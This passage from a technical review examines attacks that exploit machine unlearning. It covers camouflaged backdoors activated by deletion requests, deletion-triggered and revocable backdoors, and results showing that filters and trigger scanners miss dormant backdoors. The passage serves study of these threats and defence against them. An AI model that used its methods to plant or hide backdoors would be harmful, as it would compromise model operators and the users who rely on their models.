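Suppose retraining would produce the error with probability 80%, and $\delta$ is 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the approximate method must produce it at least 71% of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$ the minimum falls to 29%, and with $\varepsilon=3$ to 4%. The argument therefore works for a tight guarantee but is weak for a loose one. It doesn't apply to the many methods for neural networks that have no guarantee.

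Some of those methods imitate retraining poorly. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) used eight approximate methods to try to delete all the poison from a model. The team includes several of the researchers who introduced the camouflaged attack. They tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on film reviews, and limited each method to a tenth of the original training computation. No method removed every kind of poison.

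Results varied with the poison and the model. Training further on the remaining data repaired most of the damage from poison meant to lower overall accuracy. In the hardest case, accuracy recovered from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method usually failed against targeted poison. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, and in the overall-accuracy test it reduced the classifier to random guessing. *MUBox* (2025), a later benchmark of deletion methods, also found that their success at removing poison depends heavily on the type and setting of the attack.

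An operator might not notice such a failure. Pawelczyk and colleagues first tested deletion methods with a standard check, which uses the model's loss to infer whether an example was in the training data, and most methods did well. The researchers then planted examples with known random noise and looked for traces of that noise in the model after deletion. By this stricter test, no method had fully removed the planted examples.

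Experiments on simpler models support two proposed explanations for why the effect of poison is hard to undo. First, poison moves the model's parameters much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing its effect takes more steps than a deletion method that uses little compute allows. Second, it moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data can't move them back.

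Camouflage might survive deletion in the same way, leaving the attack dormant even after the operator deletes the camouflage points. Both explanations could apply, but Pawelczyk and colleagues deleted the poison, so all their remaining data were clean, whereas the data remaining in a camouflaged attack still include the poison. Further training on that data can push the model towards the planted error.

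The strength of that push is uncertain. A large network may have memorised the poison images during the dormant phase, which would leave their loss low and their gradients small. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested deletion by further training alone. The published successes with PUMA and first-order unlearning don't settle the question, because those methods use the gradients of the deleted images directly.

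### When an update goes too far

An approximate update can also change the model more than retraining would. In the one-number model from the previous section, deleting the value 14 should move the fitted mean from 5 to 4. The gradient for that value is $-9$, so a step of gradient ascent with rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_u=5-9\eta.$$

One step at a rate of $1/9$ moves the model to exactly 4. A lower rate falls short and a higher one overshoots. A second step at the same rate moves the model to about 2.9, because the loss on the deleted value keeps growing and nothing in the update stops the model at 4.

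When gradient ascent overshoots on camouflage images, it helps the attacker. Each camouflage image pairs the trigger with a true label, such as "dog", and gradient ascent makes the model less likely to give the image that label. In a model with a dormant backdoor, the attacker's label is often the easiest alternative. The update can therefore go beyond undoing the camouflage's effect and train the model to misclassify triggered images.

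Zhao and colleagues' results look like a case of this. Their camouflage was 3% of CIFAR-10, or 1,500 images, and the attacker deleted one sixth of them (250). First-order unlearning raised the attack success rate to 87.9%, whereas perfect deletion of all 1,500 should give only about 60.7%, the rate for poison made with the same trigger generator but without camouflage.

The settings are comparable, and the controls account for part of the excess. Zhao and colleagues applied the same update to several models, deleting the same number of images each time.

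| Training data | Images used for the deletion update | Success rate before | Success rate after | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Random clean images | 3.9% | 7.3% | 86.3% |
| Clean and poison | Random clean images | 60.7% | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | Unaltered originals of the camouflage images | 12.7% | 36.8% | 86.8% |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | The camouflage images | 12.7% | 87.9% | 83.2% |

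Deleting clean images raised the success rate by about 23 points even with no camouflage to remove. Most of those images came from outside the target class, so making the model less sure of their true labels probably favoured the target class. Deleting the unaltered originals of the camouflage images raised the rate by a similar 24 points. Only the remaining 51 points of the full increase depend on the trigger and the alterations in the camouflage.

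Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack activates mainly because the camouflage's influence is removed. Their controls show that the camouflage images have a special effect, but they don't separate the effect of deletion from that of new training in the wrong direction. A better control would apply the same update to similar triggered images that were never in the training data. If the attack's success rate rose just as much, forgetting would not explain the rise.

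Their test of different camouflage ratios is further evidence for overshooting. The next table assumes they deleted 250 images each time, as in their standard setting. The last column uses their dormant success rates for similar amounts of camouflage to estimate what retraining would give.

| Camouflage images planted | Left after deletion | Success rate after first-order unlearning | Rough estimate for retraining |
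|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 79.6% | 61% |
| 500 | 250 | 83.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 85.6% | 22–31% |
| 1,500 | 1,250 | 87.9% | 13–22% |

With retraining, leaving more camouflage in the data should make the backdoor weaker, but here it became slightly stronger. Zhao and colleagues may have trained a new trigger for each ratio, which would make the estimates rough, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points or more in the bottom row.

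The result for SISA is harder to explain. SISA retrains the affected sub-models, so it shouldn't overshoot. With 1,250 of 1,500 camouflage images still in the data, the success rate should have been around 13–22%, yet Zhao and colleagues report 89.0%. They used two shards, and even if all 250 deleted images had been in the same shard, that sub-model would still have had about two camouflage images for every poison image.

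The other attacks in their comparison show a similar jump. With SISA and the same deletion budget, their adapted version of UBA-Inf rose from 14.7% to 89.3%, and Sleeper Agent with simple camouflage rose from 37.6% to 99.4%. When Huang and colleagues deleted 20% of UBA-Inf's camouflage and retrained, the rate rose only from 21.9% to 24.3%. The SISA runs may therefore differ from their description. Deleting all the camouflage and tuning the trigger to SISA could explain the numbers, but the paper mentions neither. The SISA result is weak evidence that deleting a sixth of the camouflage is enough to activate the attack.

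A small deletion could more plausibly have a large effect with approximate methods. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* studied operators who have found only some of the manipulated examples in their data. When the attacker had manipulated 1% of the data, retraining without 80% of those examples was not enough to undo the harm. But Selective Synaptic Dampening, an approximate method, removed a BadNets backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. It weakens the parameters that matter most for the deleted examples, and the other manipulated examples presumably depended on the same parameters.

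Camouflage images all contain the trigger, so an approximate deletion method that is given only some of them may also remove the effect of the rest. But poison images contain the trigger too, so a method that weakens the model's response to it might remove the backdoor along with the camouflage.

### Deleting in parts and in batches

An attacker may want to spread the deletion over several small requests to look less suspicious, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If the operator retrains each time, only the total deleted so far matters. Besides the CIFAR-10 test in the previous section, Huang and colleagues measured UBA-Inf's success rate for different totals on two other datasets:

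| Share of the camouflage deleted | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Deleting half of the camouflage produced a higher attack success rate here than on CIFAR-10, where the rate was 32.8%. But on all three datasets, the attacker needed to delete about 80% of the camouflage to exceed a success rate of 70%.

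Approximate updates gave much less regular results. Huang and colleagues split 200 camouflage points into four deletion requests of 50 and applied an update after each request.

| Requests completed | First-order unlearning | PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| 1 | 51.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 76.7% |

After one first-order update, the backdoor worked on half of the triggered images, compared with about a quarter after a similar deletion with retraining. After two updates, it was weaker than before any deletions. The success rate ended near 77% with both methods, but an attacker couldn't count on steady progress. An operator who tested triggered images between deletion requests would get very different results depending on the timing.

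Operators may instead collect deletion requests from many users and process them together. Under exact deletion, a few extra clean deletions hardly affect the attack. In an approximate update, the gradients of the clean images mix with those of the camouflage images. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding random clean images to the request to delete the 200 camouflage points.

| Total images deleted together | Success rate, first-order | Clean accuracy, first-order | Success rate, PUMA | Clean accuracy, PUMA |
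|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83.6% | 90.5% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| 600 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| 1,000 | 67.7% | 88.6% | 74.8% | 88.1% |
| 2,000 | 53.5% | 86.6% | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 84.5% | 67.1% | 85.6% |

The paper summarises these results as success rates above 70%, but that does not hold for first-order unlearning with batches of 1,000 or more. At 5,000 images the backdoor did not activate, but using such large batches as a defence would reduce clean accuracy, which fell by almost nine percentage points from its original 93.3%. With PUMA, the backdoor still worked on two thirds of triggered images at the largest batch size.

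### How long the backdoor lasts

Some operators keep training a model on new data after release. A backdoor then tends to fade, because the new data contain no poison and the model gradually forgets the old data. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary patch backdoor fell below a 50% success rate about 20 epochs after the poisoning ended. (An epoch is one pass through the current training data.)

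Huang and colleagues then tested whether deleting camouflage could revive a fading attack. They trained a model on clean data for 200 epochs, then added 400 poison points over the next 40 epochs and 200 camouflage points during the first 20 of those. The model then trained on clean data again until the attack's success rate had dropped to 50%, when the attacker had the camouflage deleted. The rate immediately rose to a new peak, stayed around 70–80% for some time and fell below 50% only after about 80 epochs. They describe this as a fourfold gain in persistence.

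The gain was similar on CIFAR-10 and on a version of MNIST in which the digits' rotation changed over time. It also appeared with the deletion methods first-order unlearning and LIRF, which fine-tunes the model on the deleted images with random labels.

In this experiment the backdoor was already active before the deletion. Its success rate started high and fell much as the ordinary backdoor's did, so anyone testing the trigger during that time could have seen it working. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can renew a fading backdoor, but not that one attack can stay hidden for a long time and then last four times as long.

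Some of the revival may also come from the update itself. Zhao and colleagues' controls show that a first-order update on random clean images can strengthen a backdoor that never had camouflage. Huang and colleagues don't report a comparable test on their fading backdoor, so it isn't clear how much of the fourfold gain depends on the camouflage.

Fading is a problem for the attacker only if the operator trains on new data alone. If the operator keeps the old training set and periodically retrains on all of it, the model relearns the poison each time, without the deleted camouflage.

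## Activating or removing a backdoor without camouflage

An attacker can also use deletion requests to change a backdoor without planting camouflage. Some attacks create or strengthen a backdoor by having the operator delete genuine, unaltered images. Another starts with an active backdoor and uses deletion to switch it off.

### Choosing which images to delete

*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has contributed 10% to 50% of the training images, all genuine. The attacker searches simultaneously for a subset of these images whose deletion creates a backdoor and for a trigger that works on the updated model.

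For each contributed image $x_j$, let $\omega_j$ be 1 if the attacker requests its deletion and 0 otherwise. With a trigger $\tau$ and a target label $y_t$, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha\sum \ell\big(f(x,\theta_u),y\big)+\beta\sum \ell\big(f(x+\tau,\theta_u),y_t\big)+\gamma\sum_j\omega_j,$$

where the first two sums run over the attacker's test images. The first term keeps clean accuracy high, the second makes the trigger work, and the third keeps the request small. For first-order unlearning, the updated parameters are

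$$\theta_u=\hat\theta+\mu\sum_j\omega_j\nabla_\theta\ell\big(f(x_j,\hat\theta),y_j\big).$$

Yes-or-no choices are hard to optimise, so the attacker lets each $\omega_j$ take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker alternates between optimising these values and optimising the trigger, then requests deletion of every image whose value is above 0.5.

Which images does this select? If the update is small, deleting $x_j$ changes the loss on a triggered image with the attacker's label by about

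$$\mu\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\ell(f(x_j,\hat\theta),y_j),\ \nabla_\theta\ell(f(x+\tau,\hat\theta),y_t)\big\rangle.$$

Deleting $x_j$ helps the attacker when this number is negative, meaning that training on $x_j$ weakens the backdoor. The dual-generator attack of Zhao and colleagues creates camouflage images with this property. Here the attacker has to find genuine images that already have it, so a larger share of the data gives more candidates.

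The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with first-order unlearning. Clean accuracy was about 91% before the deletions.

| Poison | Attacker's share of the data | Share of all data deleted | Attack success rate, chosen deletions | Attack success rate, random deletions | Clean accuracy, chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.1% | 72.3% | 1.8% | 87.1% |
| None | 30% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 2.0% | 83.5% |
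| None | 50% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 1.7% | 78.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.6% | 58.4% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 4.1% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 81.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.9% | 86.3% | 26.7% | 79.4% |

In the top three rows, the random runs used a random trigger as well as random deletions, so the gap of 70 points or more doesn't measure the effect of the deletions alone. The objective doesn't stop the attacker from finding a trigger that would also fool a clean model. Liu and colleagues don't report how often their trigger worked before the deletions, so part of its success may not come from them.

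The unpoisoned attack also depends on an approximate deletion method, the only kind Liu and colleagues tested it with. If an operator retrained without 2,000 ordinary photographs, the new model would be trained only on genuine data, and there is no obvious reason for it to have a backdoor. The attack exploits the errors that approximate methods leave behind. A camouflaged attack doesn't need those errors, because deleting the camouflage perfectly can activate the backdoor.

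In the poisoned version, the attacker adds a trigger of their choice to a few images from the target class, keeps the true labels, and later selects contributed images for deletion as before. Random deletion is a fair control here because the trigger is the same. With 1% poison, the attack success rate was 37.4% before deletion. Random deletions lowered it, while the attacker's chosen deletions raised it by 21 to 49 points. The final rates were still 6 to 14 points lower than without poison, so poisoning lets the attacker choose the trigger but doesn't make the attack stronger. The poisoned version also beat random deletion against SISA, but there the attacker used 3% poison and knew which shards held their images.

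Before the deletion, the unpoisoned attack leaves no altered images in the data and no planted behaviour in the model, so no inspection would find tampering. The poisoned version is easier to notice because nothing suppresses its trigger. Before the deletion, the trigger already worked on 23% of images with 0.5% poison and on 37% with 1%.

Both versions need a lot of data. In these tests, the attacker owned at least 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and had between 800 and 2,050 of them deleted. Zhao and colleagues' attacker planted 2,000 images and had 250 deleted. Success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. When Liu and colleagues' attacker could only query the model and had to train a surrogate, the unpoisoned attack succeeded between 22% and 65% of the time, even with 40% of the data.

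### Strengthening a weak signal by deleting clean images

The weakness of the poisoned version is that its trigger appears only in the target class, so the model can learn the association before the deletion. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, spread the trigger over more than one class. They call their attack UNCLEAN, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a faint trigger to images from the target class and from a class that a surrogate model represents very differently. All the images keep their true labels.
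2. The operator trains on them, and the model sees the trigger with conflicting labels.
3. The attacker asks for the deletion of unaltered images from the second class, including clean versions of the ones that carry the trigger.

Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the other class is "frog". During training, frog images that contain the trigger and are labelled "frog" weaken the link between the trigger and "airplane". The deletion update then damages the model's ability to recognise frogs, which also weakens the link between the trigger and "frog". The link to "airplane" remains, with less competition from "frog".

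The triggered frog images work much like camouflage, although Arazzi and colleagues describe their attack as working without it. When they increased the share of altered images in the second class from 5% to 50%, the attack success rate before deletion fell, just as it does at higher camouflage ratios. Unlike camouflage, these images stay in the training data. The attacker asks to delete only ordinary photographs, so a filter that checks deletion requests for altered images would find none.

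Arazzi and colleagues altered about 5% of the training data and tested five approximate deletion methods. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Deletion method | Attack success rate | Accuracy on remaining data | Accuracy on deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before deletion) | 28.3% | 70.8% | 78.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 78.2% | 71.5% | 7.0% |
| Fisher Forgetting | 92.7% | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 88.5% | 62.2% | 17.6% |
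| Gradient ascent | 78.6% | 66.3% | 4.4% |
| Random labels | 78.6% | 65.6% | 14.0% |

On all four of their datasets, the rate started between 26% and 28%. It ended between 48% and 94%, depending on the dataset and the deletion method.

The last column shows how drastic these updates were. A model retrained without some of its frog photographs would still recognise most frogs. One would expect accuracy near zero after deleting an entire class, or after an update that goes much too far. Exact deletion would probably not activate this attack, because the triggered frogs would still be in the data with their true labels, but Arazzi and colleagues didn't test this. Their classifiers were also weak, with about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 91% for Liu and colleagues' model.

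The choice of images matters more than the design of the trigger. When Arazzi and colleagues altered random images from the second class instead of those least like the target class, the success rate before deletion was between 86% and 100%, so the backdoor was already active. With the least similar images, a random trigger came within 14 percentage points of the full attack's final success rate on every dataset, though the trigger was visible. In these tests, the full attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 before deletion was 39.1%, compared with 28.3% in the main results.

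Arazzi and colleagues report an improvement of more than 32% over the earlier attack, which is the average gap in percentage points across two architectures. However, the two attacks weren't tested under the same conditions. For ResNet, they give the earlier attack's final success rate as 45.0%, which matches Liu and colleagues' published result with 0.5% poison and an attacker who owned 10% of the data. Liu and colleagues had reached 86.3% with 1% poison and an attacker who owned half of the data. Arazzi and colleagues used 5% poison.

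### Both designs under the same rules

Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection to UNCLEAN, which is that its attacker asks the operator to forget the clean versions of altered images, but the operator trained on the altered ones. An operator who checked each request against the training records could refuse it. Not every operator would check, and *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines attacks on operators who don't verify that the requested data were ever in the training set.

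Zhao and colleagues therefore tested UNCLEAN under its original protocol and under a stricter one, in which the attacker could delete only images that the operator had trained on. The stricter version allowed up to 250 deletions on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet-10 (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), the same limits as for their own camouflaged attack. The table shows the attack success rate before and after deletion.

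| Dataset | Deletion method | Camouflaged attack | UNCLEAN, original protocol | UNCLEAN, training records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SISA | 8.9% → 89.0% | 14.3% → 83.5% | 15.8% → 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PUMA | 13.7% → 87.0% | 22.8% → 47.4% | 21.3% → 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-order | 12.7% → 87.9% | 22.8% → 41.7% | 21.3% → 39.5% |
| ImageNet-10 | SISA | 10.7% → 80.3% | 30.3% → 65.7% | 31.2% → 66.9% |
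| ImageNet-10 | PUMA | 13.8% → 80.7% | 24.8% → 66.2% | 23.8% → 62.0% |
| ImageNet-10 | First-order | 14.4% → 82.1% | 24.8% → 50.3% | 23.8% → 55.4% |

Under the stricter rule, UNCLEAN's final success rate changed by at most seven points, and it rose in three of the six cases. Checking requests against the training records would block the original protocol, but an attacker could switch to the stricter one with little loss in success rate.

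In every row, the camouflaged attack had a lower success rate before deletion and a higher one afterwards. With first-order unlearning on CIFAR-10, its success rate rose by 75 points, while the two versions of UNCLEAN gained 18 or 19. UNCLEAN also reduced clean accuracy more there, by about 17 points compared with ten for the camouflaged attack. These results come from the inventors of the camouflaged attack, who optimised it for this kind of small deletion. UNCLEAN did far better in its inventors' tests, where the updates almost entirely erased the deleted data.

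The SISA rows are weak evidence. Exact deletion of images that were never in the data should change nothing, yet UNCLEAN's success rate rose by 69 points on CIFAR-10 under the original protocol. This adds to earlier doubts about whether the SISA runs match their description.

Zhao and colleagues' test without the camouflage generator shows more directly what camouflage contributes. In that test, deletion raised an already high success rate by only eight points, to 69.4%. Camouflage lets an attacker plant poison strong enough to work by itself and still keep the success rate low while the backdoor is dormant, whereas an attacker without it has to start with a weak signal and rely on the deletion update to amplify it.

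### Using deletion to remove the backdoor

In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use deletion to deactivate a backdoor that is active from the start. The attacker later has some of the poison deleted so that an investigator who tests the model finds no backdoor. They call this a revocable backdoor. *Revocable Backdoor for Deep Model Trading* (2024) had already used the term for a backdoor that a seller puts in a trial model and withdraws after the buyer pays. That seller needs no deletion request because they control the model.

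In Song and colleagues' attack, a neural network that generates the trigger is trained for two main goals. The backdoored model should give triggered images the target label, and after the deletion it should give them their true labels. These goals conflict because a trigger that affects the model strongly is harder to remove. During training, the cosine similarity between the gradients for the two goals, taken with respect to the generator's parameters, stayed around −0.65, so a step towards one goal usually undid progress on the other.

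Song and colleagues reduce the conflict in two ways. They keep the same images for poisoning and deletion throughout the optimisation, which removes some random variation. When the two gradients oppose each other, they also replace $g_u$ with

$$g_u-a\,\frac{\langle g_b,g_u\rangle}{\lVert g_b\rVert^2}\,g_b,$$

where $a$ sets how much of the opposing part to remove. At $a=1$, the new gradient is at right angles to $g_b$. With both measures the cosine rose to about −0.35, though some of that follows automatically from the formula.

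The poison consisted of 2,500 correctly labelled images, which made up 5% of CIFAR-10 and half of the target class. The attacker had 250 of them deleted with first-order unlearning.

| Version | Attack success rate before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| Without the removal goal | 97.5% | 32.5% |
| Both goals, without the conflict measures | 98.6% | 68.6% |

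Pursuing both goals without managing the conflict between them worked much worse than ignoring removal. The full method improved on the version without a removal goal by only seven points, so most of the effect comes from the deletion update itself. The same update cut the success rate of COMBAT, an existing clean-label backdoor that was not designed to be removable, from 98.5% to 46.0%. The deletion method from *Unrolling SGD* cut the success rate of Song and colleagues' backdoor to 4.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 82.9%.

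Weaker backdoors were easier to remove. With 0.5% poison, the attack success rate fell from 69.7% to 5.3% after deletion, though the 250 deleted images made up all of the poison.

At 5% poison, 2,250 altered images remain in the training data, where an investigator could still find them. They would also bring the backdoor back if the operator retrained from scratch. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that a model needs only a few examples to learn a regular pattern such as a trigger, which it then applies to other images. This is consistent with *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, where retraining failed when some of the poison remained, and with Song and colleagues' results. Their attack succeeded 89.9% of the time with 3% poison and 98.4% with 5%, so its success rate after retraining with the remaining 4.5% would probably fall between the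 two, although they tested only approximate deletion.

Even a model that no longer responds to the original trigger may keep part of the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several defences to backdoored models until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other small pixel changes that produced the attacker's label, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such changes can often fool clean models too, but the ones they found shifted the model's internal representation in much the same direction as the original trigger had, which suggests that the backdoor was still there. Song and colleagues measured success only with the original trigger, so their results don't rule out a similar remnant.

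## Why defences miss the attack before deletion

Before releasing a model, an operator can filter the training data, examine the trained model or watch how it responds to particular inputs. Researchers have tried all of these checks on models in the dormant phase, and most of the checks found nothing.

A check can find nothing because it is weak or because there is little to find. A negative result is evidence that camouflage works only if the same check flags a model with an ordinary, active backdoor and does not flag a clean model. Some of the published tests don't meet that standard.

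### Filters that look for unusual training images

A data filter has the most to find during the dormant phase, when all the planted images are in the training data. But many filters run each image through a trained network and compare its features, the numbers the network uses to represent the image internally, rather than the images themselves. Camouflage changes what the network learns, so it can change the features too.

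For targeted poisoning, Di and colleagues measured how far the planted images' features lay from those of ordinary images, using a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 data with 1% poison and 1% camouflage. The altered birds (the poison) were about as far from the average bird as clean birds were, and the altered deer (the camouflage) were similarly close to other deer. Di and colleagues conclude that filters based on feature distances would fail.

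The evidence for this is thin, because the measurements come from a single trial in which the attack had succeeded, and Di and colleagues didn't run a filter. The result also depends on how the attacker makes the images. Gradient matching doesn't require a planted image to have features like the target's. Some older attacks do make the features similar, and Di and colleagues accept that a distance filter might catch those attacks. Bullseye Polytope, their alternative to gradient matching, works similarly to the older attacks, so it may be easier to filter. Di and colleagues also concede that newer defences against gradient-matching poison might work against their attack.

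For backdoors, Huang and colleagues tested three filters on UBA-Inf:

- Spectre rescales the features so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction. A small group of images that share an unusual feature, such as a trigger, then stands out.
- ABL relies on the speed of learning. A rule like "trigger means airplane" is easy to learn, so the loss on poison images falls early in training. ABL sets aside the images with the lowest early loss.
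- D-BR transforms each image, for example by rotating it, and measures how much its features change. Features that depend on a trigger tend to change more than features that depend on the whole object.

All three defences depend on the network using the trigger as a shortcut. When camouflage images contradict the shortcut, the network has to learn each poison image more as a separate exception. The poison images then have less similar features, and their loss no longer falls unusually early in training.

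Against an ordinary patch backdoor, the filters caught between about half and nearly all of the poison images. With UBA-Inf's camouflage in the data, Spectre and ABL caught only about 10% of them, and D-BR caught about 30% at best, on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. Enough poison remained after filtering with Spectre or D-BR that the attack success rate was around 20% before the camouflage was deleted and above 85% afterwards.

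Huang and colleagues set ABL to isolate 10% of the training data, so catching about 10% of the poison is no better than choosing images at random. They counted only planted images, so their results don't show how many ordinary images the other two filters discarded.

Camouflage may make this kind of poison easier to find in another way. UBA-Inf's patch poison carries wrong labels, and a network that can't use the trigger should take longer to fit them. A filter for mislabelled images, which often flags those whose loss stays high, might therefore do better than ABL, which flags those whose loss falls quickly. Huang and colleagues didn't test such a filter, and it would find little in a clean-label attack.

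In federated learning, the operator never sees the training images and has to filter the participants' updates instead. One defence takes the median of the proposed values for each parameter, and another discards the extremes and averages the rest. *BadFU* tested both:

| Dataset | Aggregation rule | Attack success rate before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary averaging | 24.1% | 97.0% |
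| MNIST | Median | 1.1% | 84.0% |
| MNIST | Trimmed average | 1.4% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary averaging | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 6.6% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed average | 7.2% | 77.0% |

The rows for ordinary averaging show the result of full retraining. *BadFU* points out that the defences helped mask the backdoor during training. An operator who used them would have had even less reason to suspect the model, although the backdoor still activated later.

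### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse examines the trained model rather than the data. It assumes that a backdoored model has one class that a small pattern can force on almost any image. For each class $t$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,\theta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term favours patterns that make the model choose class $t$, and the second favours small masks, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask found for class $t$, the anomaly index is

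$$a_t=\frac{s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)}{1.4826\times\operatorname{MAD}(s)},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. A class with an index below −2 needs a suspiciously small pattern. (Some papers drop the minus sign and flag values of 2 or more.)

Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels, the MAD is 10, and the attacker's patch covers 9 pixels. In a model with an active backdoor, the search can find something close to the patch, which gives an index of about −3.4. In a dormant model, the patch fails on most images, so the search needs a larger pattern to work on nearly all images. If that pattern covers 45 pixels, the index is about −1.0 and the defence does not flag the class.

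Huang and colleagues obtained the following indices for the target class. The dormant attack success rates are in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary backdoor | BAMU | UBA-Inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −4.82 | −2.76 (36.7%) | −0.75 (21.9%) |
| MNIST | −2.86 | −2.64 (90.1%) | 0.18 (29.4%) |
| GTSRB | −2.66 | −2.41 (28.4%) | 0.48 (22.2%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −3.58 | −2.59 (38.0%) | −0.80 (16.6%) |

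Neural Cleanse flagged every ordinary backdoor and every model with BAMU's simpler camouflage, but no model with UBA-Inf's. This is good evidence that UBA-Inf's camouflage hides the trigger from this detector. UBA-Inf's lower success rate may not fully explain the result, because on GTSRB its success rate differs from BAMU's by only six points, while their anomaly indices differ by almost three.

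The same team ran Neural Cleanse on the 25 combinations of poison and camouflage described earlier. It flagged two, both with 1,000 poison points. One had 200 camouflage points, a success rate of 31.1% and an index of −3.68. The other had 400 camouflage points, a success rate of 19.0% and an index of −2.21. The other 23 passed, all with success rates below 30%. But the index doesn't closely follow the success rate. One model with a rate of 29.0% passed easily at −1.19, while another with a rate of 6.9% came close to the threshold at −1.92.

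The UBA-Inf paper also tests two other scanners, Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA, and reports that all three detected the ordinary backdoor. But by the threshold of −2, Pixel-Backdoor narrowly missed it on MNIST (−1.95), and AEVA missed it on GTSRB (−1.35) and Tiny-ImageNet (−1.90). UBA-Inf's success in evading AEVA on those two datasets therefore can't be attributed to its camouflage.

None of these scanners suits targeted poisoning, which has no trigger to reconstruct.

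### Testing how the model reacts to triggered inputs

STRIP checks individual inputs. It blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and asks the model to classify each blend. A blend of a dog and a ship should produce uncertain and varied predictions. If the image contains a patch that triggers an active backdoor, the model may give the attacker's label almost every time. STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over $N$ blends:

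$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{nk}\log p_{nk},$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for blend $n$. For example, a prediction split 50%, 30% and 20% among three classes has an entropy of about 1.03 with natural logarithms. If one class gets 99% and nine others share the rest, the entropy is about 0.08. Unusually low entropy suggests a backdoor. In a dormant model the trigger rarely determines the prediction, so blends with a triggered image have about the same entropy as other blends.

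Beatrix examines the network's activations, the signals passing through its layers, and records which features normally occur together in each class and how strongly. If the model classifies a picture of a dog with the trigger as an airplane, the picture may activate a combination of features that real airplanes don't. If the trigger has no effect and the model classifies the picture as a dog, the combination is normal for that class.

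Both tests need triggered inputs, which researchers can supply because they know the trigger. An operator doesn't know it and may receive no triggered image until the attacker is ready to use the backdoor. In the attack that Huang and colleagues describe for continuously trained models, however, the attacker queries the model to decide when to request the deletion, and STRIP could examine those queries.

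### How much camouflage it takes

Alam and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Beatrix on ReVeil models with increasing amounts of camouflage. The table shows scores for the patch trigger at a camouflage ratio of 1 and, in brackets, at a higher ratio where the detector missed the backdoor.

| Dataset | STRIP (flags positive scores) | Neural Cleanse (flags 2 or more) | Beatrix (flags 7.38 or more) |
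|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.024 → −0.017 (3) | 2.12 → 1.77 (3) | 31.76 → 7.01 (4) |
| GTSRB | 0.023 → −0.023 (3) | 2.63 → 1.19 (4) | 9.37 → 5.75 (4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.016 → −0.034 (2) | 2.14 → 1.88 (2) | 15.77 → 5.43 (4) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.021 → −0.019 (3) | 2.29 → 1.92 (3) | 18.97 → 6.06 (4) |

At a ratio of 1, all three detectors flagged the model on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked on 63.4% of images at this ratio, so the alarm was correct. The backdoor escapes detection only with enough camouflage, and the amount depends on the detector. Beatrix's score on CIFAR-10 was more than four times its threshold at a ratio of 1 and just below it at a ratio of 4. A threshold of 7 would have caught the model even at a ratio of 4, though lowering a threshold usually causes more false alarms.

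Some of the Neural Cleanse results are also close to the threshold. The CIFAR-10 score of 2.12 is an average of five runs, so some of those models may have passed. The scores at higher ratios, 1.88 and 1.92, are not far below the threshold.

With the patch trigger, Alam and colleagues planted about 500 poison images in CIFAR-10, so a ratio of four camouflage images per poison image means planting another 2,000. UBA-Inf evaded Neural Cleanse on the same dataset with 600 poison points and 200 camouflage points, a ratio of one to three, so no single ratio is safe for every attacker.

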